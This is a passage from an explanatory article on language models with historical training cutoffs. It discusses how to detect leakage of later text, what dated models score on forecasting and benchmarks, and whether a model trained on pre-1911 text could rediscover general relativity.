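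Levine and colleagues found that recent transcription models sometimes add modern facts when converting page scans to text. Conventional software avoids this but makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raises this to about 70%. The team also used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits.

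Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the 54 billion tokens of text they used in *A Language Model from 1913*, but they still describe complete removal as challenging. The ChronoGPT team likewise writes in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) that its selection of text "is not immune to error".

The usual check is whether text from after a model's cutoff is harder for it to predict. Yan and colleagues report that DatedGPT's perplexity on company headlines starts to rise around each model's cutoff, and conclude that the models have seen no later text. The rise shows only that they saw little of it. As RedPajama's Wikipedia copies showed, a model can fit older text best and still have trained on newer text. A few later documents would hardly change the perplexity, but they could contain the answer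 to a test question. Direct questions about later events, like the one about 1936, are a useful second check.

### Why these models cannot replace a frontier model

A dated model can't show what Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored without later knowledge, because it only shows what a model of its own size and training can do. The 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gets 25%. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. These come close to Gemma 3 4B and the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, but their fine-tuned 2024 version scored only 23.1% on MMLU in Yan and colleagues' tests.

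If a frontier model answers a hard question from 2019 and a model with an earlier cutoff doesn't, the frontier model may have memorised the answer or may be more capable. Subtracting one score from the other can't separate these two explanations, for the same reasons that a weak clean control model is unreliable.

Levine and colleagues made a better comparison by training a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on recent web text. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on tests of knowledge. Scanning errors and the choice of subjects in old books may explain much of the remaining lead. Only the large companies could afford to train a twin of a frontier model on old text, and there may not be enough old text to do it.

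Comparisons within a dated family avoid the difference in size. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT rate about 61,000 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. For each year's headlines, they compared the model from the year before with the 2024 model, which could have read about what happened next. They then fitted

next-day return = β₁ × (earlier model's rating) + β₂ × (2024 model's rating − earlier model's rating) + other terms

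A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the ratings was associated with a return 0.264 percentage points higher. Yan and colleagues attribute this association to later knowledge.

However, β₂ could be positive without any such knowledge. Two models that each judge headlines with some random error will together predict returns better than either does alone. To test this, the team could replace the 2024 model with another that also predates the headlines. If β₂ stayed about as large, later knowledge could not be the cause.

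### What a model scores when it cannot know the answer

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used dated models to measure how a model scores with no memory of the outcomes. They studied 429 documents (221 statements and 208 sets of minutes) released between February 2000 and January 2026 by the committee that sets US interest rates. A model asked to forecast inflation from a 2021 statement may have been trained on text reporting that prices rose sharply in 2022.

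To test for memory alone, they left out the documents and gave each model only a date. The question was whether the first official estimate of US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2% a year. There were 100 quarters, from 2000 to 2024. A model's score for a quarter was

score = ln p("above") − ln p("below")

AUC is again the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Each pair here has one strong quarter and one weak quarter. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, but a model that knows nothing about the outcomes can score higher if its general impressions of a period happen to be right.

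Suppose growth was strong in two of five early quarters and four of five later ones. A model that has no information about any single quarter gives all the later quarters the same high score and all the early ones the same low score. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a strong quarter with a weak one. The model ranks 12 pairs correctly and 2 wrongly, and ties on 10. Ties count as half, so its AUC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71.

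Arunkumar and colleagues found this effect in real models. Their main reference was a "gated" version of ChronoGPT, which answers questions about each year with the checkpoint from the end of the previous year.

| Model | Could its training data include the outcomes? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on growth before the year began | No | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, gated | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | Only up to 2011 | 0.64 |
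| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | Yes, for 99 of the 100 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes, for most | 0.66 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Yes, for most | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes, for most | 0.83 |

The paper gives an AUC of 0.64 as the score that models can reach without knowing the answers, but the 2011 checkpoint could have seen 47 of the 100 outcomes. On the other 53, its AUC was 0.59. The 2015 and 2019 checkpoints reached 0.66 and 0.70 on outcomes from after their cutoffs, though on only 37 and 21 questions. So an AUC of 0.64 is still not evidence of memorisation by itself.

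A second set of questions shows that a baseline of 0.5 can be badly misleading. The questions gave the dates of 74 interest rate changes and asked whether the committee had raised or lowered rates. A gated version of DatedGPT had an AUC of 0.79 on the 31 changes it could be asked about. Arunkumar and colleagues do not know why, so they drew no conclusions from this set, even though one modern model scored 0.95.

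On the growth questions, the seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them beat gated ChronoGPT by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for seven comparisons. But gated ChronoGPT may be too easy to beat, because its answers come from many checkpoints. If some checkpoints lean towards "above" more than others, this adds noise to its ranking of the quarters.

The 2024 checkpoint is a harder test because one model answers everything. The modern models led it by 0.02 to 0.19, but no lead remained significant after the correction. The checkpoint could also have memorised the outcomes, so a small lead over it doesn't rule out that both remember them. The larger modern models probably remember which years were good and bad, but their size may also give them better general impressions of each period. There is no clear sign that they remember individual quarters. Their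 AUCs within the same year were only 0.53 to 0.62 after an adjustment for how each model responds to words such as "first" and "fourth".

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's answers about quarters before and after its own cutoff. Memorisation should raise scores on the earlier quarters, but three of the five checkpoints scored higher on the later ones. All five differences were small enough to be due to chance.

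### The same documents in an open corpus

The researchers then tested whether Min-K% could identify which of the documents a model had trained on. They could check the results for OLMo 2 because its main pretraining data are public and searchable. They searched these data for 14-word sequences that had not appeared in any earlier committee document, since the committee often repeats whole sentences.

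They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The last one they found was the statement of 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. A tester who relied on the stated date would have assumed that OLMo 2 had been trained on a year of statements that were apparently missing from its main training data. A document they did not find could still have been in that data in another form, or in data from a later training stage.

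Min-K% mostly detected the type of document and its period, rather than whether the document was in the data. Its AUC for separating documents found in the data from those not found was 0.77, but this fell to 0.54, which could be chance, when the researchers compared only documents of the same type from the same year. Document type had raised the first figure because Min-K% is good at telling statements from minutes, and 183 of the 189 statements up to 2022 were in the data, compared with 69 of 183 sets of minutes.

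### Too few quarters to detect an effect on forecasts

A language model may remember outcomes without using them when it reads a document. To measure how remembered outcomes affect forecasts, Arunkumar and colleagues had each language model answer questions about the latest document, such as whether it described the risk of inflation as high or low. They put the answers into a statistical model that estimates the current quarter's growth from economic data. The statistical model made 150 monthly forecasts for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024, leaving out the two most disrupted quarters of 2020.

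They compared the size of the errors, measured as root mean squared error (RMSE), with those of gated ChronoGPT:

premium = 100 × (RMSE with gated ChronoGPT − RMSE with the other model) / (RMSE with gated ChronoGPT)

The 2024 ChronoGPT checkpoint lowered the RMSE from 1.962 to 1.895, a premium of 3.4%. This tied for the highest premium among the eight models that could have known most of the outcomes, and the lowest was −0.9%. None of the premiums was statistically significant. The test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a premium only if it was 8.8% to 13.1% or larger, depending on the model.

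The estimates also depended on single years. Without 2021 all eight premiums were negative, and without 2020 none was. The 2011 checkpoint's estimate swung in the same way, from −4.1% to +4.9%, which memory can't explain because that checkpoint's training data ends before any of these outcomes.

The small effect is hard to interpret for another reason. Without any text, the statistical model had an RMSE of 1.913, slightly worse than always predicting the average of past growth (1.890), and adding the documents did not reliably improve it. Memory of the outcomes could affect the forecast only through a few answers about the tone of a text, so this was a narrow test of what a model could do with such memory.

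More data would help, but each year adds only four quarters. The smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of quarters, so detecting a premium of 3.4% would take roughly 7 to 15 times as many quarters, or 80 to 190 years of forecasts. Researchers can collect thousands of forecasting questions or programming problems much sooner. For economic forecasts, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing memory directly with questions that give only a date, and comparing the scores with those of models whose training data cannot contain the answers.

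### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Giving a model an earlier cutoff could also test whether it can discover something new. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for general intelligence by training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

*Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an early attempt at something similar. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of experimental results, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses,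 which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without connecting the observations.

This failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter 1913 model scored 27.9% on a set of harder school science questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that cannot answer those questions has no realistic chance of deriving general relativity, whatever its cutoff.

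A success would need careful checking too. A single misdated later textbook in the training data could contain the theory, and talkie's knowledge of the 1940s shows how easily such text gets through. The questions can also reveal part of the answer. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead to general relativity. An examiner today already knows which of the many puzzles mattered, something a physicist in 1911 had to work out. For a fair test, the examiner would have to choose prompts without using that knowledge, for instance by drawing them at random from the open problems physicists were discussing at the time.
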